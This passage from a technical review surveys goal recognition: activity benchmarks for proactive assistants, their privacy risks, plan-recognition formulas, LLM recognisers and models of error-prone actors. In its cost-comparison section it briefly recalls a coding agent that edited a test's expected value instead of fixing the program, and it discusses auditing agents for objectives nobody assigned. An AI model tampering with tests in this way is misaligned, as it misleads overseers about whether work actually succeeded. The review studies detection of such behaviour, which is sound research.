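| Category of next goal right | 41% | 51% | 43% |
| Similarity of predicted next goal | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Yan and colleagues summarise these results as gains of 32.0 points in understanding and 10.25 in prediction. Both numbers are differences in average cosine similarity, multiplied by 100, so the 32-point gain doesn't mean that the models identified 32% more goals.

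The near-perfect segmentation is weak evidence that a model can find a boundary inside one app or recognise one goal that runs through several. Each action reaches the model as a line of text that begins with the app's name, and the real boundaries fall where the app changes, so a model could do well just by noticing when the name changes. Even with correct boundaries, some descriptions were weak. In a sample of 100 correctly segmented records, most of the weakest descriptions were too general or left out details.

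Fine-tuning improved prediction less, and mainly for users seen in training. For the three models with results on both groups, it raised category accuracy by about ten percentage points on those users and four on new ones, which suggests that much of what the models learned was the habits of particular users. Prediction was much more accurate when past goals were described first. One fine-tuned model predicted the right category 50% of the time from a list of described goals, but only 8.5% when trained to predict directly from the actions.

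### What generated activity can show about people

To generate activity, a language model used a profile and a scenario to write a sequence of intentions, each a short task in one app. An agent then carried out each task on a simulated phone. Another model discarded intentions that did not suit the profile, along with runs whose final screen did not show success.

This procedure removes much of what makes real streams hard. The prompt specified that intentions should follow logically from one another, and the filter removed failed attempts, so the generated streams should contain few interruptions, abandoned tasks or changes of mind. The clicks also come from an agent, so the data can teach a model what ordering a coffee looks like on a screen but are poor evidence of when people order one or what they do when the shop is closed.

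The training results fit this view. A model trained only on activity from generated profiles placed 95.7% of segments correctly on the real test data, but its descriptions scored only 0.35 for similarity. Training on all three subsets raised the similarity score to 0.49, though the combined set was also larger.

In *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison of real and generated training data, using more than 500 hours of recordings from desktop computers, mostly students'. They fine-tuned a model on either 741 real or 741 generated examples to judge whether the user needed help at a given moment. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 62.1% with the generated examples and to 74.0% with the real ones. This result is compatible with Yan and colleagues' because they added generated data to real data, while Tang and colleagues replaced real data with generated data.

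Tang and colleagues also measured how people's use of AI assistants clusters in time:

B = (σ − μ) ÷ (σ + μ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between uses. Perfectly regular use gives −1, and values near 1 mean short bursts separated by long pauses. People scored 0.787. A language model that decided at the same moments whether to ask for help scored 0.166, so it did not reproduce the human rhythm even with realistic moments to choose from.

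### Judging when a user wants help

An assistant can identify the current goal correctly and still be a nuisance if the user doesn't want help with it. Two desktop benchmarks test this, using different methods to determine whether help was welcome.

*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProactiveBench, which covers coding, writing and daily life and has 6,790 generated events for training and 233 events from real activity for testing. The assistant may propose a task or stay silent. A separate judging model, trained on annotators' judgements, predicts whether a user would accept the proposal. It agreed with the annotators in 91.67% of 120 test cases, but the annotators were also outsiders, not the users themselves. The best assistant reached an F1 of 66.47%, and half of its proposals were still false alarms. When GPT-4o could revise its proposals after feedback from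 the judging model, its false alarms fell from 51.9% to 44.7%, but its recall fell from 98.1% to 56.8%, largely because it stayed silent more often.

ProAgentBench counts a user as needing help when they turned to an AI assistant, which happened in 7,222 of 28,528 recorded events. This is stronger evidence than an outsider's opinion, but it misses times when users would have welcomed help but didn't think to ask. The most accurate model without fine-tuning, DeepSeek-V3.2, predicted whether users needed help with 64.4% accuracy, 60.8% precision and 81.1% recall. Predicting the type of help was harder, and no model that relied on prompting alone exceeded 38.2% accuracy.

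Those scores imply that help was needed in half of the test moments, and that the model offered it in about 52% of the rest. If help were needed in only a quarter of moments, close to the share in the recordings, the same error rates would give a precision of about 34%. The true figure might be higher, because Tang and colleagues deliberately chose moments without need that resembled those with need.

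### User models built from continuous observation

In their main tests, Tang and colleagues gave the model the previous five minutes of activity, which contain little about a person's habits or longer projects. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps a growing list of statements about the user, each with a confidence score. A language model proposes statements from screenshots or other records, retrieves related ones from the list, and revises them using the new evidence. A wedding invitation on the screen might produce "the user is invited to a friend's wedding" with a confidence of 1.0 and "the user needs to buy or rent a suit" with 0.4. The second is a goal that might not appear in any session for weeks.

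Eighteen people judged statements the system had inferred from their last 200 emails and found 76% correct. Five others ran it on their computers for five days and found 79% correct. Shaikh and colleagues describe the confidence scores as well calibrated, citing Brier scores (the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, where lower is better) of 0.17 and 0.28. That description is generous, because a system that gave every email statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored 0.18, and one that always gave 0.5 would have scored 0.25. However, most of the errors were in the safer direction, with the system giving true statements too little confidence.

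*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, tested how far a long history helps with prediction. It used a month of ordinary phone use by 20 people, about 1,800 hours in all. The study's model, LongNAP, reads the last 16 actions, writes a guess about what the user is doing, and uses the guess to search its notes on that person. It then predicts the next eight actions, roughly two minutes of activity. The researchers trained a separate copy for each person. On a scale from 0 to 1, LongNAP's predictions had an average similarity of 0.38 to what people did next, compared with 0.27 for Gemini 3.0 Flash when given examples from the same person's past.

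Only 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5, the level at which the main activity roughly matches. Among the tenth of cases where the model was most confident, 25.9% reached that score. The average score ranged from 0.30 for the least predictable person to 0.46 for the most predictable. LongNAP predicts actions, and a person may pursue a predictable goal through unpredictable actions, but these results suggest how often an assistant that tries to anticipate its user would be wrong.

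Continuous observation also takes a lot of computation, especially on a phone. *FC-MIR* reduces the load by dropping blurred and near-identical frames and stitching scrolled screens into one image. On 20 real recordings, a two-billion-parameter model summarised the activity almost as well from 44% of the sampled frames (similarity 0.76) as from all of them (0.77). With only the last frame, the similarity was 0.70.

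Producing useful suggestions was harder than producing summaries. Four experts gave the operations suggested by a larger model 90% of the available marks for relevance but only 59% for usefulness. They disagreed widely on usefulness, with individual totals ranging from 48 to 96 out of 120.

### The cost of a wrong offer

Shaikh and colleagues' assistant, Gumbo, weighs each offer by its expected value. Let P be the probability that the user would value the suggestion, B its benefit, C₁ the cost of an unwanted interruption and C₂ the cost of withholding useful help. Offering is better than staying silent if

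P × B − (1 − P) × C₁ > −P × C₂

which is the same as P > C₁ ÷ (B + C₁ + C₂). With a benefit of 4, an interruption cost of 5 and a cost of 1 for withholding help, the assistant should speak up if P is above 0.5. If the user is in the middle of a presentation and an interruption costs 15, P must exceed 0.75. An assistant with only a 26% chance of being right should make offers only where an interruption costs less than about a third of B + C₂.

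The rule's main weakness is that a language model estimates all these numbers. The rule also judges each suggestion separately, although a tenth interruption in an hour is worse than the first. Shaikh and colleagues therefore added a limit of one suggestion a minute. The five participants rated a quarter of the suggestions as strong or excellent. Many of the poor ones concerned work that the user was already finishing or had finished. *ProAgent* (2025) studied an assistant that uses sensor data and reported a related problem. Feedback from 20 participants suggested that the assistant should not offer help merely because a relevant object or situation is present.

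Chai and colleagues' benchmark penalizes models for making offers in records with no goal to find. It multiplies a model's F1 by 1 ÷ (1 + ln(1 + n)), where n is the average number of offers the model makes in each of these records. When n is 1, the score falls by 41%.

Filtering out doubtful predictions also removes some that would have succeeded. When Yan and colleagues discarded predictions with a confidence below 0.60, 40% remained, and their agent carried out 29.4% of those successfully, up from 22.7% without the filter. For every 100 predictions, the filter cut failures from 77 to 28 and successes from 23 to 12.

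### Privacy

A system that infers goals from everything on a screen reads messages, bank pages and medical searches, and records conclusions that the user never stated. One participant's model correctly recorded that they were unhappy with their job. The messages also involve friends and colleagues who never agreed to take part.

Shaikh and colleagues' system includes a filter that checks whether the user would expect the system to receive certain information. In the email study, participants still flagged 7 of 180 statements as violations. One person objected to statements that named their friends. Another flagged three statements, including at least one based on a phishing email that the system had treated as evidence of the person's own interests. An outsider could therefore plant a false goal in someone's profile by sending them a message. In the five-day study, the filter also treated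 one participant's conversations about sensitive topics as permission to store them.

One way to protect users' privacy is to process their data on their own devices. The two-stage description method and FC-MIR's small model are steps toward this, and Shaikh and colleagues used openly available models so that people could eventually run the system themselves. In their study, though, the models ran on the research team's servers, and one participant would not have installed the system without knowing and trusting the researcher. Local processing also doesn't protect the profile from someone else with access to the device, or from an application that the user has allowed to query it. Consent given at installation may also become less meaningful over time, since two of the five participants sometimes forgot that the system was observing them.

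Another reply is to ask the user to confirm. Yan and colleagues' agent acts only after the user accepts its suggestion, and Gumbo lets people edit or delete what it has recorded about them. One participant wanted Gumbo to ask before relying on a doubtful inference. Shaikh and colleagues suggest asking when new information seems out of character, which might also catch the phishing email. Confirmation can stop a wrong inference from causing a wrong action, but the system has already read the screen by then, and each question adds an interruption.

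To protect participants, Tang and colleagues filtered out sensitive applications, such as banking and medical ones, and let participants delete any screenshot without giving a reason. They acknowledge that this may bias the data towards less private work, so their results may be least informative about the goals people most want to keep to themselves.

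## Plan recognition: comparing actions with plans for each candidate goal

The methods described so far rely on what a language model has learned about why people use computers. Plan recognition is an older approach that relies on an explicit description of what each action does. The observer uses this description to work out how an actor with each candidate goal might proceed, then compares those plans with the recorded actions. This reverses planning, in which a program is given a goal and searches for actions that reach it.

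### The goal recognition problem

A goal recognition problem has four parts:

- a domain model, which lists the facts that can be true or false and the actions that change them
- the initial state, meaning the facts that are true at the start
- a set of candidate goals, each consisting of facts that the actor may want to make true
- the observed actions, in order but possibly with gaps

The domain model gives each action preconditions and effects. For example, `mv report.txt old/` requires that the file and the folder exist, and it moves the file from its former place into the folder. A plan for a goal is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one in which the goal's facts are true, and its cost is usually the number of actions. A plan fits the observations if it contains the observed actions in the same order, even if other actions come between them. Unlike the trajectories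 in earlier sections, the record has no screens or tool results, because the observer can calculate the state from the model.

Most early recognisers compared actions with a library of ready-made plans. *Domain Independent Goal Recognition* points out that such libraries take a long time to build, can't hold every plan, and slow the recogniser down as they grow. A domain model avoids this by letting a planner generate plans as needed.

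### Turning a detour into a likelihood

Ramírez and Geffner's first version of this idea, from 2009, kept a candidate goal only if the observed actions fitted one of its cheapest plans. A single unnecessary step could therefore rule out the true goal. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), replaced this test with a comparison of two costs. For each goal g, a planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O and the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between them is

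D = c(g, with O) − c(g, without O)

If D is negative, the observed actions are a short cut to the goal, and if it is positive they are a detour. The method assumes that the probability of each kind of plan falls exponentially with its cost, in proportion to exp(−b × cost). The likelihood of the observations is then

P(O | g) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(b × D))

where b is a positive number that sets how strongly the actor prefers cheap plans. Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with the prior as usual.

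In an invented shell session, the only observed command packs a project directory into an uncompressed archive. The candidate goals are to back up the project and to free disk space. The project has four files, and the command for uploading to the backup server takes one file at a time. Deleting an old log would free just enough space.

| Candidate goal | Cheapest plan with the archive | Cheapest plan without it | D | Likelihood (b = 1) | Posterior (equal priors) |
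|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back up the project | Archive, upload (2 commands) | Upload four files (4) | −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Free disk space | Archive, delete the archive, delete the log (3) | Delete the log (1) | +2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Creating the archive saves two commands if the user is making a backup but adds two if the user is trying to free space, because the user must then recover the space the archive takes up. If the observer already knew that the disk was nearly full and gave freeing space a prior of 0.8, the posterior for a backup would be 0.65 instead of 0.88.

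The method can also handle an unnecessary command. Suppose the user ran `ls` before making the archive. A plan now counts as avoiding the observations if it leaves out either command, so D becomes +1 for the backup and +3 for freeing space. Both likelihoods fall, to 0.27 and 0.05, but the posterior for the backup is still 0.85.

Ramírez and Geffner use a grid example to show why the method must consider plans that avoid the observed actions, and not only how much those actions add to the cost of the best plan. An actor can move only horizontally or vertically, and its first move is up. One possible destination is directly above the start, and two others are above it to the left and right. The upward move is on a shortest route to all three. But an actor heading straight up could avoid that move only by taking a detour, whereas the other two destinations have equally short routes that begin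 sideways. The upward move is therefore better evidence for the destination directly above. In the extreme case where every plan for a goal includes the observed actions, D is minus infinity and the likelihood is 1.

In another of their examples, an actor wanders across an 11 × 11 grid towards one of six destinations, along a path that doesn't match a shortest route to any of them. The 2009 method would have rejected all six. The newer method ranks three destinations on the left highest at first, then others as the path bends, and finally the correct one.

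The method finds the two costs by running an ordinary planner twice for each goal. It adds a marker to the domain model that becomes true only once the observed actions have occurred in order. One run searches for a plan that reaches the goal with the marker true, and the other searches for a plan that reaches it with the marker false.

Ramírez and Geffner tested this on six domains, using observations sampled from plans they had generated for a hidden goal. In the domain closest to software, a hacker attacks up to 20 machines, and each problem has about 15 candidate goals, such as stealing data from a given server. With a fast planner that stops at its first solution, the recogniser took less than six seconds per problem and always ranked the true goal highest, sometimes tied with others. Once it had seen at least half the actions, there were no ties. The method did less well on a puzzle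 with 20 candidate goals. With a planner that guarantees an optimal plan, it needed 20 to 35 minutes per problem. With the fast planner, it took under a minute but missed the true goal in about a quarter of problems, even when it saw every action.

### Assumptions behind the costs

The calculation considers only the best plan of each kind. If a goal has four equally good plans and one contains the observed action, the likelihood should be about 0.25, but the formula gives 0.5. The method also assumes that actions have predictable effects and that both actor and observer know the full initial state. In software, a download may fail, and usually neither the user nor the observer knows every file on the machine.

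The number of commands is also a crude measure of what an actor would avoid. In the earlier example, a coding agent changed a test's expected value, and this edit had an assumed likelihood of 0.02 under the goal of repairing the program. Counting commands treats the edit as one wasted step, with D = +1 and a likelihood of 0.27, the same as for a harmless extra command. To lower this to 0.02, the observer would have to raise b to about 4 or count tampering with a test as more steps than other edits, and the domain model determines neither number. Further errors arise when an actor plans badly and takes a longer route because it has overlooked a shorter one.

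### Counting landmarks

Running a planner twice for every candidate goal is slow. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, avoid this by using landmarks, which are facts that must be true or actions that must occur at some point in every plan for a goal. For example, a user must at some point have a working printer to print a file. The recogniser works out the landmarks for each candidate goal in advance and counts how many the actor has reached.

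Finding every landmark is as hard in the worst case as planning, so the method looks only for those it can find quickly. It works backwards from the goal, and if all the actions that could produce a needed fact share a precondition, that precondition becomes a possible landmark. To confirm it, the method removes every action that would make the precondition true and checks that the goal can no longer be reached. This check is fast because it uses a simplified version of the problem in which actions never make a fact false.

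In the paper's main worked example, an actor stacks lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. The observer sees the actor lift E off A and put it on D. Pereira and colleagues give three ways to score the candidate goals. The first is the share of a goal's landmarks that the actor has reached. The second calculates that share for each part of the goal, such as "R is on E", and averages the results. The third weights each landmark by 1 ÷ n, where n is the number of candidate goals that share it, so landmarks found in only one goal count most.

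| Word | Landmarks reached | Share | Average over parts of the goal | Weighted by uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| BED | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| SAD | 5 of 11 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

RED, the true goal, ranks first on every score. But both RED and BED need E on top of D, so the two observed actions support them equally. RED is ahead because block R was already free at the start. The scores measure how near each goal is to completion, including progress the actor didn't make, so an observer shouldn't read them as probabilities.

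Landmark counting also misses steps that are useful but not necessary. In the archive example, the user could have uploaded the files one by one, so making an archive is not a landmark for a backup. The archive command raised the probability of a backup to 0.88 under the cost comparison, but it would add nothing to the backup goal's landmark score.

Landmark-based recognition is fast. Once it has the landmarks, its running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals, landmarks and observed actions. An early version, in Pereira and Meneguzzi's *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (2016), was about ten times as fast as earlier methods. In the 2019 tests across 15 domains, the landmark recognisers never took more than a second. Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method took up to 25 seconds, and their 2010 method took up to about 1,200 seconds, the time limit.

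If the observer sees every action, the averaged and weighted scores always rank the true goal first, though possibly in a tie. This guarantee fails when one candidate goal is part of another. Someone who is going to move a file must first find it, so "find the file" will be complete while "move the file" still looks unfinished. With 30% or fewer of the actions visible, landmark counting was usually no more accurate than the slower methods, because the observer often saw few landmarks. Pereira and colleagues' recogniser can also return goals that score within 10 or 20 percentage points of the leader, which raises the chance of including the true goal but leaves more goals to choose from.

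### Recognising goals from UNIX and Linux commands

Researchers tried goal recognition on real computer users long before these methods existed. Lesh and Etzioni (1995) built a recogniser for UNIX, an operating system that people control with typed commands. It starts with a large set of candidate goals and discards those that the user's commands could not serve. It requires every command to help either a later command or the goal itself, but it doesn't require people to choose the most efficient plan.

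Suppose a user enters a directory of papers with `cd`. The recogniser discards the goal of finding a free printer, since changing directory wouldn't help. The user then lists the files. The recogniser keeps the goal of finding out how much space the directory takes up, because the user may be working it out file by file, even though a more direct command exists. When the user searches one paper for the word "motivating", the recogniser rejects the disk-space goal and the goal of finding a file with that paper's name. The user may still be looking for a file that contains the word.

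The test began with 249 candidate goals, including 129 kinds of file search and 105 pairs of other goals. Students received tasks in plain English and carried them out with ordinary commands. On a workstation of the time, the recogniser processed a command in 1.4 seconds on average. It eliminated every goal that was inconsistent with the record, but it rarely narrowed the candidates to one. Students looking for a file named "core" used only `cd` and `ls` until they found it. More than half of the candidates remained because these commands fit almost any file search.

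A set of remaining goals can be useful if they have something in common. When students looked for a file that contained "motivating" and had a name ending in ".tex", 37 candidates remained, all involving finding a file that contained some word. The recogniser reached that point after four commands on average, about 12 commands before the students finished. An assistant could have offered to search the files without knowing the rest of the goal. These results come from only two to four students per task.

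Lesh and Etzioni also noticed that their recogniser would rule out fewer goals if it had a better domain model. For example, changing to a directory of papers could help someone find a printer if one of the files listed the printers. In a complete model, most actions can contribute to most goals, so the rule against irrelevant commands eliminates very few goals, and telling the rest apart requires probabilities.

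Blaylock and Allen (2004), in *Statistical Goal Parameter Recognition*, learned those probabilities from examples. They collected the Linux corpus described earlier, whose 457 successful sessions contain 43 types of command. Their recogniser needs no planner. It counts how often each type of command follows another in sessions with a given goal, and multiplies these frequencies:

P(g | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(g) × Π P(aᵢ | aᵢ₋₁, g)

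A separate component fills the blanks in the template, such as the name of the file to move. It learns which position in a command usually holds the relevant value. For instance, the first argument of `mv` is often the file the user's goal concerns. The recogniser can therefore handle file names that never appeared in training.

The recogniser makes a prediction after a command only if it is confident enough. Its best guess was right 35.1% of the time, and it was predicting the correct template by the end of 37.9% of sessions. When it could predict two templates, one was right 66.7% of the time. Many goals were similar, such as finding a file by name and finding it by extension. The recogniser also mistook steps for goals, predicting that a user wanted to find a file when the user wanted to find it and then move it.

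Some users misled the recogniser by making mistakes. Blaylock and Allen's follow-up paper, *Recognizing Instantiated Goals using Statistical Methods*, describes a user who was trying to find a file by name but repeatedly used `grep`, which searches the text inside files. For the rest of the session, the recogniser predicted that the user was looking for text. The prediction fit the commands, but the user had misunderstood what `grep` does.

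The follow-up also tested the recogniser on 5,000 artificial emergency-response sessions generated by a planning program. Its best guess was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% on the Linux sessions in the same study. The artificial set had ten times as many sessions and about half as many goals, so clean data explains only part of the difference. Blaylock and Allen also blame the shell, because its commands are hard to describe as planning actions. For example, `ls` shows file sizes only with the option `-l`, and many commands have dozens of such options. Most later research on plan recognition used generated plans, so its high scores are weak evidence of performance on records like the Linux sessions.

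### Language models as goal recognisers

A language model can attempt the same task without a planner or training examples. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested four models on problems from four of the standard planning domains: stacking blocks, inferring a student's activity on a campus, delivering packages by truck, and moving containers with cranes and robots. The prompt contained the domain model, the initial state, the candidate goals (14.5 on average) and the observed actions. The model had to give each goal a probability and name the most probable goal or goals. For comparison, the researchers ran landmark counting on the same problems.

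Accuracy here is the percentage of problems in which the true goal is among those that the recogniser names.

| Recogniser | 10% of actions observed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 44.8 | 59.4 | 69.0 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 68.5 | 76.7 | 85.6 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 37.1 | 45.5 | 55.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 44.8 |
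| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 21.2 | 24.5 |

A recogniser can score higher on this measure by naming more tied goals. One that always named every candidate would score 100% without helping the observer identify the goal. GPT-4o came close to doing this in the campus domain, which has only two candidate goals. Given 10% of the actions, it scored 100% but named both goals in 14 of the 15 problems.

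Gusmão and colleagues therefore also report precision. The score for each problem is 1 ÷ n if the true goal is among the n goals the method returns, and zero otherwise.

| Recogniser | Goals named at 10% | Precision at 10% | Goals named at 100% | Precision at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 1.3 | 39.4 | 1.2 | 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.9 | 27.6 | 1.3 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 14.9 | 1.3 | 66.3 |
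| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 16.4 | 1.8 | 32.1 |

With few observations, GPT-OSS-20B had much higher accuracy than landmark counting because it named almost five goals per problem, but its precision was much lower. With every action visible, GPT-OSS-20B had higher precision than landmark counting. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell when it saw 30% of the actions instead of 10%, because it cut its list from 4.6 goals to 2.0 and often dropped the right one, although its precision rose to 22.4%.

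Surprisingly, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time of the tests. Gusmão and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how well each one combines a growing series of observations. The amount of reasoning probably also explains part of the gap. GPT-OSS-20B produced between about 7,000 and 11,000 tokens per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced only about 1,200, and the required list of scores and explanation must have taken up much of that. The prompt also asked for the scores before the explanation, so a model that did not reason beforehand had to score the goals without working anything out. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether reversing the order would help.

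The prompt also omitted the fact that the list of actions might have gaps. Some models found that an action's preconditions were not met and concluded that the sequence was impossible. In one such case, GPT-OSS-20B gave every goal the same probability, and Qwen sometimes refused to answer. Qwen often returned nothing, so its scores mostly reflect failures to produce a usable answer. GPT-5.4 made errors even when it was given the complete plan, and missing actions can't explain those. In one of those cases, it got the final stack of ten blocks wrong.

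There seems to be no published test of newer models on these problems. Models have improved a great deal since, so tracking the position of a few dozen objects is probably no longer a serious obstacle. On planning itself, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 against an established planner. Gusmão and colleagues describe the results of such tests as close to parity on familiar domains. Models have done worse when researchers replace meaningful names with arbitrary ones, which suggests that they partly rely on knowing what trucks and packages usually do. Nobody has yet tried this with goal recognition. Such a test would matter less for an ordinary website, where button labels are meaningful and an observer should use them.

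Landmark counting is also faster and cheaper for now. In this study, it took 2 to 5 seconds per problem on an ordinary processor, while GPT-5.4 took 7 to 18 seconds and cost about two cents. However, all the recognisers had an accurate domain model and a list of candidate goals that included the true one, and real computers don't come with either.

### What the method needs in a browser or an operating system

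If the list of candidate goals leaves out the true one, the observer can become confident in a wrong goal. Suppose the user in the archive example wanted to email the project to a colleague, and the mail program also takes one file at a time. The archive would also save two commands for this goal. With all three goals on the list and equal priors, backup and email would each have a probability of 0.47. If email is missing, backup gets 0.88, and the observer cannot tell from the calculation that a goal was left out.

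One way around this is to let any combination of facts be a goal, as *Domain Independent Goal Recognition* does. The observer then doesn't have to write a list, but the number of possible goals grows exponentially with the number of facts, and the domain model must still contain the facts that matter. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a cooking robot that uses what a person says and does to infer their goals without a fixed list. It made fewer mistakes than the methods it was compared with, both without a list and with a list of 30 goals, but a kitchen has far fewer possible actions than a web browser.

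The domain model is harder to supply. Shell commands have manuals that describe what they do, but a web button marked "Continue" may save a form on one page and place an order on another, and its effect may depend on data held by the company that runs the site. *Natural Language PDDL (NL-PDDL) for Open-world Goal-oriented Commonsense Regression Planning* observes that classical planners fail in open settings because they assume complete models. It proposes a version of PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, that describes facts and actions in ordinary words.

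Small errors in a domain model can change the inferred probability of a goal. If the model of the archive command omitted the disk space that an archive takes up, D for freeing space would fall from +2 to +1, and the probability of a backup would drop from 0.88 to 0.77.

Language models can write domain models, but not yet reliably. *ALPSBench* (2026) asked nine language models to write them for 24 new domains. The resulting domain models usually had valid syntax and let a planner find plans that ran, but those plans were rarely valid under the correct domain model. A recogniser using such a model would calculate plan costs correctly, but for an environment that works differently from the real one. The language models also got much worse at finding faulty actions when the prompt gave less specific hints.

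In software, an observer can test its model of a command's effects by running the command in a copy of the machine and comparing the files before and after, then correct the model if it predicted different changes. This is much harder for a button that sends a payment. Recent research on using goal recognition to decide when to help, such as *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, still uses grid environments, where the designer knows every action's effect.

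A goal missing from the candidate list is a more serious problem for someone auditing an AI agent than for someone designing an assistant. The designer of a travel site's assistant can cover most of what users want with a few dozen templates. An auditor is looking for an objective that nobody assigned, so whoever wrote the list may well not have thought of it.

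## Inferring the goals of agents that make mistakes

Suppose a user wants to move a folder of photos to an external disk. They plug in the disk, create a folder on it called "Photos", and permanently delete the original folder before copying anything. Anyone watching could still tell what they were trying to do. But the cost comparison used in plan recognition would give this goal a likelihood of zero, because no plan that includes the deletion can achieve it. People also misclick, retry and abandon plans halfway, so an observer needs a model of the mistakes an actor with a given goal tends to make.

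The simplest such model treats errors as random noise. Under a Boltzmann policy, the actor is most likely to take the best action for its goal, and the probability of any other action falls exponentially with how much worse it is:

π(a | s, g) ∝ exp(α × Q(s, a, g))

where Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking action a in state s when the goal is g, and a larger α means fewer errors. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (Bayesian IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour, usually relies on this model. To infer a goal, it computes such a policy for each candidate and uses it as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

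But many mistakes last longer than one action. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who leaves home without their keys. An observer might call it a slip if they turn back after one step, but if they get as far as the bus stop, they probably failed to plan ahead. Under a Boltzmann policy, the walk to the bus stop can only be a long series of separate slips, which is very improbable.

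### Planning with a limited search

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, place the error in the planning instead. Their model actor looks for a plan but examines only a limited number of possible states. It carries out the partial plan it has found, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The model draws the search budget at random from a distribution that makes very long searches rare. The search is also noisy, choosing which state to explore next with probability

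P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g) ÷ γ)

where f(s, g) is the cost of reaching s plus a rough estimate of the remaining cost to the goal, and γ sets the amount of randomness. A poor estimate produces recognisable mistakes. If it ignores locked doors, for example, the actor may head straight for a door without collecting the key.

The observer's algorithm, sequential inverse plan search (SIPS), works backwards from this model:

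1. Draw a set of hypotheses from the prior over goals, each with a goal, an empty plan and the same weight.
2. When a new observation arrives, run the limited search for any hypothesis whose plan doesn't yet extend that far.
3. Multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observation if the actor had followed that plan.
4. Add up the weights of the hypotheses that share a goal, and divide by the total to get that goal's probability.
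5. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, copy the strong ones and drop the weak ones. Then try out some new goals and some revised plans, so that a goal discarded early can return.

The observer extends plans only to cover the actions recorded so far, so it does not have to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

In one test, an actor in a maze wants one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. The actor uses its first key on a door in front of the blue gem, without collecting the two other keys it needs, and gets stuck. SIPS infers that the actor wants the blue gem when the door opens, even though the actor can no longer reach it.

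The next table shows the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first after half and after three-quarters of the trajectory. The last column gives results for a version of Bayesian IRL that had access to the test trajectories in advance, which made its calculations manageable but would be impossible in practice.

| Domain (candidate goals) | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance access |
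|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journeys (3) | 0.56, 0.67 | 0.42, 0.92 | 0.44, 0.86 |
| Keys and gems (3) | 0.74, 0.74 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.60, 0.80 |
| Lettered blocks (5) | 0.84, 0.91 | 0.49, 0.56 | 0.80, 0.96 |
| Attacks on servers (20) | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.05, 0.05 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than chance at keys and gems or at server attacks because its calculation had not converged. On server attacks it also took an average of 1,069 seconds per step, against 28 for SIPS. These results are good evidence that SIPS saves computation but weaker evidence that it models errors better. The version of Bayesian IRL with advance access overtook SIPS in every domain by the three-quarter point, and the imperfect trajectories came from SIPS's own model of the actor, with matching settings. On trajectories from five people, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time for keys and gems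 and 73% for blocks.

Eight people judged the actor's goal in ten trajectories, six of them flawed or failed. Their judgements correlated more strongly with the inferences of SIPS (0.89) than with those of Bayesian IRL (0.51). In one trajectory, the actor turned back to fetch a key that only the blue gem required, but Bayesian IRL still favoured the yellow gem. It assumes that actions contain random noise, which makes it fairly likely that an actor will undo its own steps.

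### Slips, short-sighted plans and confused goals

Alanqary and colleagues added two more kinds of mistake to this model. At each step the actor may carry out an action it didn't plan, or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. For example, an actor spelling "pear" with lettered blocks might stack "paer". People who saw this recognised the intended word. The Boltzmann model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to spell from "paer".

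Across all the trajectories, the full model's correlation with human judgements was 0.87 for keys and gems and 0.86 for blocks. But simpler models fitted slightly better when the only mistakes were slips, and the Boltzmann model also did well on planning mistakes that the actor corrected within a move or two. The full model's added complexity is most useful when a mistake is long or irreversible.

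Alanqary and colleagues assume that the actor and the observer agree about what each action does, so their model doesn't account for the common mistake of misunderstanding an action's effect. It would probably also infer the wrong goal for the Linux user in Blaylock and Allen's study who misunderstood `grep`.

### Learning how a particular actor behaves

Another approach is to learn an actor's habits from examples. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) illustrates the benefit with a person who always walks to the grocery shop through a park to the north. Another route to the shop is just as short but starts by going east, as does the route to work. If this person sets off east, an observer who assumes only that people take short routes can't tell whether they are going to the shop or to work, but one who has seen their earlier walks would infer that they are going to work.

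GRAIL collects demonstrations for each candidate goal and trains a separate policy to imitate them, quirks included. It then scores a new, partial trajectory against each policy:

score(g) = −(1 ÷ T) × Σ ‖π_g(sₜ) − aₜ‖²

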